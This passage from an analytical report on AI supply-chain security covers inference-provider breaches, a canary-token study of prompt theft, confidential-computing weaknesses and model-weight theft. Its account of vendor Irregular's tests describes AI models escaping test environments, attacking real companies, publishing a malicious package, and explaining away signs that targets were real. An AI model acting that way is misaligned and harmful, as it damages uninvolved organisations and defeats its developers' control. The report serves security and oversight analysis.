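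Delaying updates is also risky, as TSMC's experience with unpatched machines shows. A three-day delay would have made no difference there, because Microsoft released its fix about two months before WannaCry appeared. But a delay could matter when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, so some common update tools skip it for security fixes. That is sensible, although it means customers have to trust whoever decides what counts as a security fix.

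Isolation limits the damage when these measures fail. LiteLLM's developers are splitting their pipeline so that tests, security scans and publishing run in separate environments, and they are replacing permanent publishing tokens with ones that expire quickly. If they had done this earlier, the infected Trivy could still have run, but it would have found no token for publishing LiteLLM. Malware can still use a short-lived token before it expires. In *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, Hudson Rock infers from the captured files that the attackers probably took both temporary cloud tokens and permanent keys from the financial data company S&P Global.

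For an AI developer, isolation probably matters more than any check on incoming packages. Researchers want to try new tools quickly, and coding agents now install packages no person has looked at. The developer can allow this on machines that hold no publishing tokens and can't reach the model weights. For everything else, it can block direct downloads from outside and keep an internal copy of PyPI that offers only locked versions at least a few days old. This is close to what TSMC did in 2018, in that staff in a hurry can't skip the check.

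## Customer data and model weights held by cloud and inference providers

Isolation can keep a poisoned package away from a developer's model weights, but several AI developers keep their weights on other companies' machines. Anthropic runs Claude on computers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI runs its models on Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other clouds. Google serves Gemini from its own data centres, and Meta owns most of its machines but rents some.

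Inference providers, which run models for other companies, mostly work with models whose weights anyone can download. The secrets on their machines are what customers add, such as confidential prompts, training examples, keys to other services and adapted versions of the models.

### What a provider can see

A prompt travels to the provider encrypted, and a server called a gateway decrypts it, checks which customer sent it and passes it on. From then on the provider's software handles plain text, because running a large model on encrypted text is too slow to be practical. The answer takes the same route back, so anyone who controls the gateway or the program that runs the model can normally read the prompt and the answer.

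How long the text stays on a provider's systems depends on what the provider logs. Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR). *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that under this setting, the provider doesn't routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. This gives a thief less time to find the text, but the provider still has to read it to process the request.

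Customers who adapt a model hand over much more. They upload example conversations for training or, if they have a lot of data, may instead give the provider a key to their own cloud storage. They also run evaluation jobs to test the adapted model, and a job may need a password or key for another service, which the customer stores with the provider.

The weights have to be in the GPUs' memory, in usable form, for as long as the model runs. There is usually also a stored copy nearby so the machine can reload the weights after a restart.

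A cloud company that only rents out machines has less reason to touch any of this, because customers bring their own software. But it controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers, and a flaw in it can expose all of them. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes how researchers used such a flaw to read 127 GB of a host's memory at the cloud company DigitalOcean from an ordinary virtual machine.

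### The two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026. On 6 October it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's bulletins with its customers' notices. The intruder had reached evaluation job settings in a limited number of customer accounts, including keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or prompts.

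That changed on 9 November, when Fireworks published the findings of investigators it had hired from Palo Alto Networks. The early October intrusion had also affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's story.

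The same update disclosed another intrusion, through one of Fireworks' own vendors. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that on 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later an intruder used that provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

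*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the update. Fireworks noticed the later intrusion on the day it happened and has seen no successful entry into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. It replaced credentials, removed excessive permissions and temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading training datasets themselves. It also said it had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its inference service, which uses zero data retention by default.

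Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group that steals access to AI models and resells it, known as LLMjacking. It hasn't explained how the group first got the internal credentials. It is also unclear whether the group carried out both intrusions. Claims Journal links it only to the one in early October and reports that Fireworks gave no information about who was behind the later one, while 杨 attributes both to the same criminals.

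### What Uber, Notion and Cursor lost

On 7 October someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read a cloud storage area that Uber had built for Fireworks, and took names, addresses, dates of birth and pictures of driving licences. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports that 149,346 people were affected, based on Uber's filings with US states. An earlier figure of about 7,870, in Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), covered only three states.

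Uber cut its connections to Fireworks on 9 October, when the vendor contacted it. On 13 October it established that the intruder had used the credentials to reach Uber's data, according to Reuters' *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). David found that Uber's alerts never went off. That isn't very surprising, because the storage area was there for Fireworks to read, and the intruder's access looked like Fireworks' own.

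Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to sort customers' AI chats into categories. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to be made-up test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) confirms that the final dataset contained chat transcripts from under 1% of its workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, which makes the writers harder to identify. But people often put their names, employers and passwords into chats, and Notion advised affected customers to treat the contents as exposed.

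The attack went furthest at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and belongs to SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* sets out the steps:

1. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy records of coding agents' work from a storage area that the two companies shared. Most of the records dated from 2025.
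2. A few records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. With these the attacker got into some of the online business tools that Cursor uses.
3. Those tools gave access to archived source code, customer support messages and more credentials.
4. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the store from which Cursor's users install add-ons.

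The malicious copy was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Anthropic had not published it, and no flaw in Anthropic's product was involved. Cursor says that under 0.05% of users had agent records leaked and under 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. These shares are small, but the breach still led to malware under another company's name because the leaked records contained a few live passwords.

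No company has confirmed that one intrusion caused all three losses. According to the three accounts, the attacker didn't need to read live prompts. The data came from training records, stored chats and a shared folder, and zero data retention on the inference service protected none of these. Customers who asked Fireworks only whether it stored their prompts would have got a reassuring and apparently true answer that didn't cover this other data.

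### The Dragos experiment

Notion and Uber heard about the theft from their vendor. Customers can also look for thieves themselves, as the security company Dragos did on a very large scale between July and November 2026. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

Dragos's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canary tokens, fake secrets whose use shows that someone read the text. The tokens were unique web links and keys to Amazon cloud accounts. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded every action. Because each secret was in only one prompt, Dragos could trace its use to the exact request, model and privacy setting. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* gives the most detailed account of the method.

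Dragos also mapped the routes that prompts took. Many customers send requests through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes them to one of many inference providers, and a provider may pass them on again. Each prompt included the address of a picture on a Dragos server, so Dragos could detect every system that fetched the picture. It also sent deliberately faulty requests, which made each company along the route add its own error message to the one it had received. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system that it couldn't identify.

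Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred keys. Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying traffic at the gateway. If so, they probably had the text of each request before any retention setting applied.

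At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The thieves tested some keys within hours and searched the accounts for more credentials. They also tried to switch on the AI models that Amazon hosts, which is consistent with LLMjacking. Keys sent to two providers turned up together on one rented server, so a single attacker had probably broken into both.

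Sellers on an open marketplace for inference read customers' prompts without breaking in. They offered models at the lowest price, turned on logging and collected whatever customers sent. They seemed to be individuals at home. One, on a home connection in France, took the passwords from two prompts and typed them into a Dragos test server by hand. Dragos also found that a router's operator was sending some traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. The operator said it had stopped.

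A Chinese AI developer, which Dragos did not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It opened them in about two-thirds of the requests marked as zero data retention (ZDR) or as not to be collected. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it on six devices within two minutes.

The developer is very likely MiniMax. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) summarises MiniMax's statement of 24 November, which said that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR, and automatically visited some of those addresses. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes it confirmed and deleted the logged addresses, and it found no other disclosure of prompts or answers in the requests it checked. Automatic visits don't explain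 the workplace chat, but a log of addresses could, if staff were looking into Dragos's complaint. Dragos inferred that somebody had a stored copy of the whole prompt, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. Either way, the developer kept part of a request it should not have kept. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users to treat any secrets they had sent to three of those models as leaked.

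OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection for one model), in some cases as a precaution. It didn't name the three providers, and they may not be the three that Dragos found compromised. It linked to notices from the providers Together, Phala and Novita. Together's notice concerns prompts that leaked in June and July, so the leak began before Dragos started looking.

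Canary tokens reveal theft only if the thief uses them. Someone who copied prompts to train a model or read a company's plans would go undetected, so the true amount of theft could be much higher. Three providers were compromised, but the rate of compromise can't be calculated without the number Dragos tested.

The sample is also more informative about some kinds of provider than others. The serious findings concern resellers, routers, one Chinese developer and companies that host models for many customers at once. Dragos saw some large American providers open links again after a request, but it reported no theft of prompts at those companies. It sent prompts as an ordinary customer, so it could not examine the machines that Amazon or Microsoft sets aside for Anthropic or OpenAI, or test whether anyone could copy weights. It advised customers to choose the upstream provider themselves and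 avoid resale marketplaces. Dealing directly with the company that runs the model leaves the fewest places for a leak.

### What encrypted memory prevents

Intel and AMD processors and recent Nvidia GPUs can keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs. The provider's staff, its hypervisor and its other customers then have access only to encrypted data. This should defeat an attack like the one at DigitalOcean, because an attacker who copied another customer's memory could not read it.

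The hardware also signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside the protected area. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that a user's device can check the certificate before it sends a prompt, and that only the code inside can decrypt the prompt. An AI developer can protect weights in the same way, by storing them encrypted at the cloud provider and releasing the key only to a machine whose certificate is correct. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published designs for private inference, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing the approach.

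Encrypted memory doesn't protect against flaws in the code running inside it, and a certificate that identifies that code can't show that it is free of flaws. On 8 November an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, on a server at the provider NEAR AI. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

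Someone with physical access to a server can attack its memory encryption directly. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a device that fits between the memory and the rest of the server and feeds old encrypted data back to the processor. The attacker must also control the server's software. Most extortion groups can't meet both conditions, but a dishonest provider could, and so could a government that can give the provider orders. Memory encryption is supposed to protect against both.

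A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that the usual attestation protocol checks a server's software but not which machine it is on, so an attacker can divert a connection from a good server to a compromised one. The team tried seven ways of tying the certificate to the connection, and none stopped this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The weakness affected a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp. An attacker who had taken one server apart could, in principle, divert other people's traffic to it.

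Even so, the hardware makes theft harder for nearly everyone. Miller points out that Phala, which runs only protected machines, was apparently among the three providers that OpenRouter removed, although such providers handle 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic. The removal is awkward for companies that sell private inference, but it is a single case, and a provider can fail in ways unrelated to its machines' memory.

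### The record on stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by international experts led by Yoshua Bengio, reports no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. Weights had leaked before then, mostly through people who were allowed to have them. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week it was on file-sharing networks. In early 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an old version of that company's model.

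The Fireworks breach comes closest to changing this record. The company confirmed that an intruder had affected some customers' incomplete models, but it hasn't named the customers or explained what "incomplete" means. It could mean models still in training, which may work quite well, or partial copies of files, which would be nearly useless. Since Fireworks' business is open models, the affected models were probably adapted versions of weights that anyone can download, and the intruder would have gained only the adaptation. Cursor used Fireworks for training as well as inference, but its notice doesn't mention stolen weights.

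There is no public evidence that the intruders at Fireworks or Hugging Face accessed a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data.

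The record now contains one confirmed intrusion that reached private weights at a vendor, but no confirmed theft of a leading developer's best model. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer might never notice, and one that did might not announce it. A state that stole weights would also have good reason to use them quietly.

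Criminals may also have had little use for weights so far, because a stolen key lets them run a model at the victim's expense. Greig cites Google's investigators, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and of up to $1 million in total before the victims cut off access. A thief who took the weights instead would have to pay for the machines to run them. On this view, the lack of weight thefts partly reflects criminals' lack of interest, which could change if a buyer wanted permanent, unsupervised use of a model.

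### Stolen designs and stolen weights

A stolen chip design is hard to turn into chips. The thief needs a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuits, which can cost tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process. The thief then needs months of production at TSMC, Samsung or Intel, which have the necessary factories and would want to know whose design it was.

A thief with the weights can skip all of that. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and each takes up one byte. The model is then 1 TB, a quarter of what Lapsus$ was said to have taken from Mercor and an eighth of what Nitrogen claimed to have taken from Foxconn. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second can copy it in about 2.2 hours. At 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, copying takes 13 minutes.

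Running the model isn't difficult either. Eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs have about 1.4 TB of memory between them, which is enough for the weights with some room to spare, and cloud companies rent such servers by the hour. The thief also has to know how the model's parts fit together, which is harder to work out if the design is unusual, but free programs such as SGLang handle most common designs.

Once someone else has a model's weights, the owner can't switch the model off the way Anthropic could with Mythos Preview. Changing passwords wouldn't stop that person from using the weights, and they could train away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The weights would lose value only as better models came out.

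Experience from the chip sector is least reassuring about customer data and model weights held by cloud and inference providers. Chip companies have lost confidential files many times without seeing counterfeit processors on sale, partly because so few people can make a processor, and AI developers can't count on that protection.

### How well developers guard weights

The best counterargument is that thieves will rarely find model weights in the kinds of places where they found the Mercor and Foxconn files. Many of a vendor's staff have to open its drawings and spreadsheets, but hardly anyone needs to download the weights of a finished model, because a program loads them and people use the model through that program.

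That makes it possible to limit how fast data can leave the machines. If 10,000 people use a model at once and each receives 100 tokens (short pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes per token, the answers total about 4 megabytes a second. With outgoing data capped at that rate, copying a terabyte would take almost three days even if the thief used the entire connection, and users would notice that their answers had stopped. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way. A server full of engineering drawings can't have such a tight limit because people send large drawings from it all day.

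*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security against them. Each level should stop most attempts by a certain kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A capable professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
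| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states' cyber agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

The groups that attacked Kinmax, Foxconn, Mercor and Fireworks belong roughly at SL3 or below. A developer that really meets SL3 should therefore be able to keep its weights from such groups, even if its vendors lose nearly everything else. When Anthropic announced its limits on outgoing data, it said its protections were meant to stop attackers such as criminal groups, but not the most sophisticated attackers. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

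The levels are harder to apply when weights are in several companies' data centres, because the worst-protected copy sets the level for all of them. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and using encrypted memory. Anthropic sells Claude through three clouds, which is good for business and makes an outage at any one of them less serious, but creates more places to defend. Amazon, Google and Microsoft probably protect their machines much better than a four-year-old inference company does.

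Copies of model weights outside the main service are a bigger worry, because researchers need to open, change and compare them, often on machines with looser rules than the ones that serve customers. The intruder who reached Fireworks on 24 October came in through development machines at a rented site, and the same could happen at a much larger company.

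## One vendor's failure reaching several customers

A vendor that stops delivering can disrupt several rivals at once if they all buy from it. In the chip sector, a 2023 attack on an American parts maker shows how much a missed delivery can cost a customer.

### The attack on MKS Instruments

MKS Instruments makes parts for the machines that produce chips, such as plasma sources and gas analysers. On 3 February 2023 it found ransomware on its systems. According to its *Update Regarding Ransomware Event* (2023), the attack disrupted order processing and shipping in the company's vacuum and photonics divisions. The materials division, which sells chemicals and plating equipment, operated normally.

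Recovery took between several weeks and three months. On 27 February MKS expected to need a few more weeks, and on 1 May it told customers that virtually all its factories were back to their earlier level. It also said its sales and service staff could use their computers at customers' sites again because it had made sure the machines were safe. After TSMC's experience in 2018, a chip factory has good reason to keep out an engineer whose employer has just had ransomware. A supplier can therefore become unable to service its equipment even if its engineers are free to travel.

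MKS had expected first-quarter revenue of about $1 billion. In late February, MKS Instruments (2023) estimated that the attack would reduce that by at least $200 million. By May it had lowered the estimate to about $160 million, including $110 million in its semiconductor business (MKS Instruments, *MKSI Q1 2023 Earnings Call*, 2023). Actual revenue was $794 million, so about $46 million of the shortfall came from weaker demand.

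MKS expected to recover about 95% of the $160 million in later quarters and to lose the rest, roughly $8 million, mainly on small catalogue orders. MKS Instruments (2023) reported in August that revenue had returned to $1.0 billion in the second quarter.

On 16 February, Applied Materials, which builds many of the machines in chip factories, estimated that a "cybersecurity event" at a supplier would reduce its sales in the following quarter by $250 million, nearly 4% of what it would otherwise have expected (*AMAT Q1 2023 Earnings Call*, 2023). Applied didn't name the supplier and didn't reply when The Record asked whether it was MKS, but the timing leaves little doubt that it was.

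The $250 million was a forecast of delayed sales, all of which Applied Materials expected to recover. The company said in its *Q2 Fiscal 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) that it had mitigated most of the problem, and revenue was $6.63 billion against a forecast of $6.4 billion. It gave no final figure for the loss, but the loss was probably far below $250 million.

Even so, the forecast shows why a vendor's failure can cost its customers more than it costs the vendor. One customer expected to miss more sales than MKS eventually missed across all its customers. A chip machine can't ship with a part missing, so a cheap part can hold up a machine worth millions of dollars. Bloomberg (2023) listed Samsung, TSMC, Intel and ASML among MKS's other customers, so the same attack threatened deliveries to several competitors.

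### What an AI developer could replace

Applied could recover its sales because its customers still wanted the machines when the parts arrived. The harm to an AI developer likewise depends on whether the work can wait and how soon another vendor could take over.

AI developers can usually delay data work, because training examples that arrive a month late are still useful. When Meta paused its projects with Mercor, several competitors offered the same kind of service. A developer that switches vendors loses the time it takes to brief new experts, and perhaps some quality while they learn the job.

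A cloud outage is more like MKS's lost catalogue orders. Someone who gets no answer from a chatbot may go to a rival, and won't ask twice as many questions the next day. A developer that already runs its model in several clouds can redirect users quickly, but only if the other clouds have spare machines. Suppose three clouds each carry a third of the traffic. If one fails, each of the others has to carry half, 50% more than before. To be ready for this, the developer must normally leave a third of its machines idle, which a developer short of computing power won't want to do.

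A large training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of closely connected GPUs in one place. Developers rarely keep a spare cluster of that size, so they usually have to wait and resume from the last saved copy.

Late servers fall in between. A customer affected by a stoppage like the one at Foxconn's Wisconsin campus could order a standard server from another builder, though it might have a long wait. A server of the developer's own design takes longer to replace because a new manufacturer has to learn how to build and test it. The AI chips inside are the hardest to replace because moving a design from TSMC to another manufacturer's process can take years.

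An attack on a company like MKS is several steps away from an AI developer. Late parts delay a factory machine, which delays a new production line that would only have produced chips later. Each step leaves time to catch up, and the 2023 attack probably had no noticeable effect on AI developers.

A developer can release a model without outside testing, so losing a tester doesn't stop a product the way a missing vacuum part does. That makes the loss easier to tolerate but also more dangerous, because a skipped test may cause harm only after the release.

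### The odds with many vendors and with shared ones

The chance that at least one vendor fails rises quickly with the number of vendors. The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates. Suppose a developer has 50 vendors, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. Each vendor then has a 98% chance of getting through the year safely, and the chance that all 50 do is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of at least one breach is

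1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

Halving either the risk at every vendor or the number of vendors would reduce this to about 40%. Reducing the number of vendors is often easier for the customer. But the calculation treats all breaches alike, and a breach at a developer's cloud provider would be much worse than one at its caterer.

Sharing vendors raises a different problem. Suppose three rival developers need the same service, and any vendor that provides it has a 5% chance each year of a breach that harms all its customers.

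| Outcome in one year | Three separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A breach harms a particular developer | 5% | 5% |
| A breach harms at least one of the three | 14.3% | 5% |
| Breaches harm all three | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Average number of developers harmed | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With separate vendors, the chance of harm to all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.000125. With a shared vendor it is 0.05, 400 times as high.

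Sharing a vendor doesn't change the risk to any one developer, so a developer has little reason to avoid a vendor that its rivals use. It may even prefer that vendor, since it won't fall behind rivals who suffer the same setback. The added risk falls on the public, which could lose all three services at once. A shared vendor may also be safer, because three large customers can pay for better security. If its risk fell from 5% to 2%, each developer would be better off, but harm to all three would be 160 times as likely as with separate vendors at 5%.

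Both examples assume that breaches at different vendors are independent, meaning that one vendor's breach doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption failed badly in the Trivy attack, when otherwise unrelated organisations lost credentials through the same scanner within the same few days.

Suppose an event like that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would hit all three separate vendors, while each vendor's total yearly risk is still 5%. The chance of harm to all three developers is then just over 1%, and sharing a vendor makes it about five times as likely instead of 400 times. In the example with 50 vendors, such common causes would lower the chance of at least one breach in a year below 64%, but make a year with many breaches much more likely. Using separate vendors helps most when they also run different software, but customers can rarely find out whether they do.

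### The error at Irregular

In July and August 2026, three rival AI developers disclosed harm that had started at the same vendor, Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup that tests models' hacking ability before release. It has about 45 employees, according to Frenkel's *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

In these tests, known as capture-the-flag exercises, a model tries to break into the computers of a made-up company and find a hidden piece of information. To see what the model can do, the developers reduce the safeguards that normally block hacking. The isolation of the test environment is then the main protection for outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI said the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but Irregular's machines had a working connection.

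Anthropic found the problem because of a separate incident at OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started reviewing its own tests on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found break-ins at three organisations. They came from six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

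In the most serious of these incidents, Irregular had coincidentally given its fictional target the same name as a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour and led to a break-in at a security company. In the third incident, an unreleased research model couldn't find its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

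Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also been involved. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that, in one test, a model had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's and had operated the site with credentials it found. Irregular had found no harm beyond that site's data, though its audit was still under way.

Meta followed a day later, confirming that one of its models had broken into another organisation and blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (CNN, quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta didn't name the model, but The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

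Frenkel's article and The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) also link the Hugging Face break-in to Irregular, but OpenAI says the break-in was separate. In the Hugging Face case, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out, while at Irregular the connection was already open.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant records, which staff found while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator that has agreed to investigate. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident of similar or worse severity. The same partner had built all four tests, and faults of this kind had gone unnoticed for about six months.

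A comparison with the UK government's AI Security Institute suggests how much monitoring could have helped. In early August, the institute disclosed its own incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had deliberately connected its tests to the internet, and according to OpenAI, the institute's monitoring detected the activity three days after the tests began. Staff contained it within about an hour.

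### How each party explained it

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all called the mistake a misconfiguration, but Anthropic also described a misunderstanding with its partner. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, a source said that the connection was there to make the tests realistic and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures. If so, Irregular may have seen the connection as part of the test while Anthropic thought the test environment was sealed.

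Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* partly supports both versions. The company calls the internet access unintentional but argues that realistic tests sometimes need it. It says its check of the fictional name missed a little-known domain. It also says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's original count of about one in 23,500 runs is consistent with this, although some of those runs may not have been Irregular's. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, so at a rate close to one in 10,000, it could expect an incident every few releases.

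Irregular also says that the problem came from a single test scenario and that the developers' disclosures don't describe materially separate incidents. This is hard to accept, because Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents can share a cause without being one incident, and that Irregular's post contained nothing an outsider could check. Irregular also has an interest in making the problem look small, and Anthropic's account is much more detailed.

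But Anthropic initially judged its own models too favorably. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. It revised this in September after finding that the models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and that they pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

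Irregular provided the open connection, Anthropic didn't check it, and the models attacked real companies through it. Fixing any one of these failures would probably have prevented most of the harm. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection.

### Would separate testers have been safer?

The Next Web argues that the real danger was concentrating testing in one small company. This seems partly right, since one vendor's faulty environment exposed three developers, much as in the example of a shared vendor. But sharing a vendor also helped the developers find the fault. Anthropic told Irregular on a Monday, and Irregular told OpenAI that Wednesday. If each developer had used a different tester, and each tester had made its own mistake, OpenAI and Meta might have taken much longer to discover the mistakes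 that affected them.

More testers would also mean more places where unreleased models run with reduced safeguards, and the UK incidents show that another tester can have similar problems. More worryingly, three large customers used Irregular and none noticed the open connection for months. Customers of a well-known vendor may each assume that someone else has checked it.

The error also interrupted testing. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August, after asking testers to accept new conditions. Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Developers could tolerate a pause of a few weeks, but a pause just before a release would force them to choose between delaying it and releasing a less thoroughly tested model.

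### Regulators turn to the developers

At Kinmax, Foxconn and Mercor, the harm fell mostly on the vendor, its customers and its workers. In the tests, however, a vendor's error allowed its customers' models to attack and harm organisations that had no part in the tests and no contract that would have told them about the danger.

Politicians and regulators directed their questions to the developers. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dated 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester called misconfigurations at testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked Meta to explain how Irregular's environment was supposed to work, what standards of isolation Meta required and whether its staff had watched the tests live. She thus treated Meta as answerable for an environment that it neither built nor ran.

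The European Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The inquiry into Anthropic concerns the break-ins that began at Irregular, and the one into OpenAI concerns Hugging Face.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers this kind of testing. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

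It makes sense to hold the developer responsible first, because it chose the tester, agreed to reduce the safeguards and trained the model that did the damage. Having to answer for the result also gives it a strong incentive to inspect the vendor's work. But when several developers share a vendor, each can explain only its own tests. The Next Web points out that Irregular has no duty to disclose anything to the organisations its error harmed, and proposes regulating the security of testing companies directly. That would at least let one authority see the whole failure.

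### The nearest parallels among infected products

TSMC's infected factory tool is only a partial parallel. As at Irregular, a supplier's mistake and a skipped check together caused the harm, but TSMC bore most of the loss itself.

The LiteLLM case is a closer comparison, because there too a supplier's failure made the customer's own product dangerous to others. But LiteLLM's users had chosen to install the product, and criminals had written the malicious code. At Irregular, nobody had tampered with the models, which did the harm while working on their assigned task. A processor being tested has no comparable way to attack another company.

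TSMC's remedy was to block unchecked machines automatically. Testers can use a similar block to keep a test environment contained, by preventing any run from starting until an automatic check confirms that nothing inside can reach the internet. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify that there is no such access before every evaluation.

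## Notice, cut-off and replacement of stolen keys after a breach

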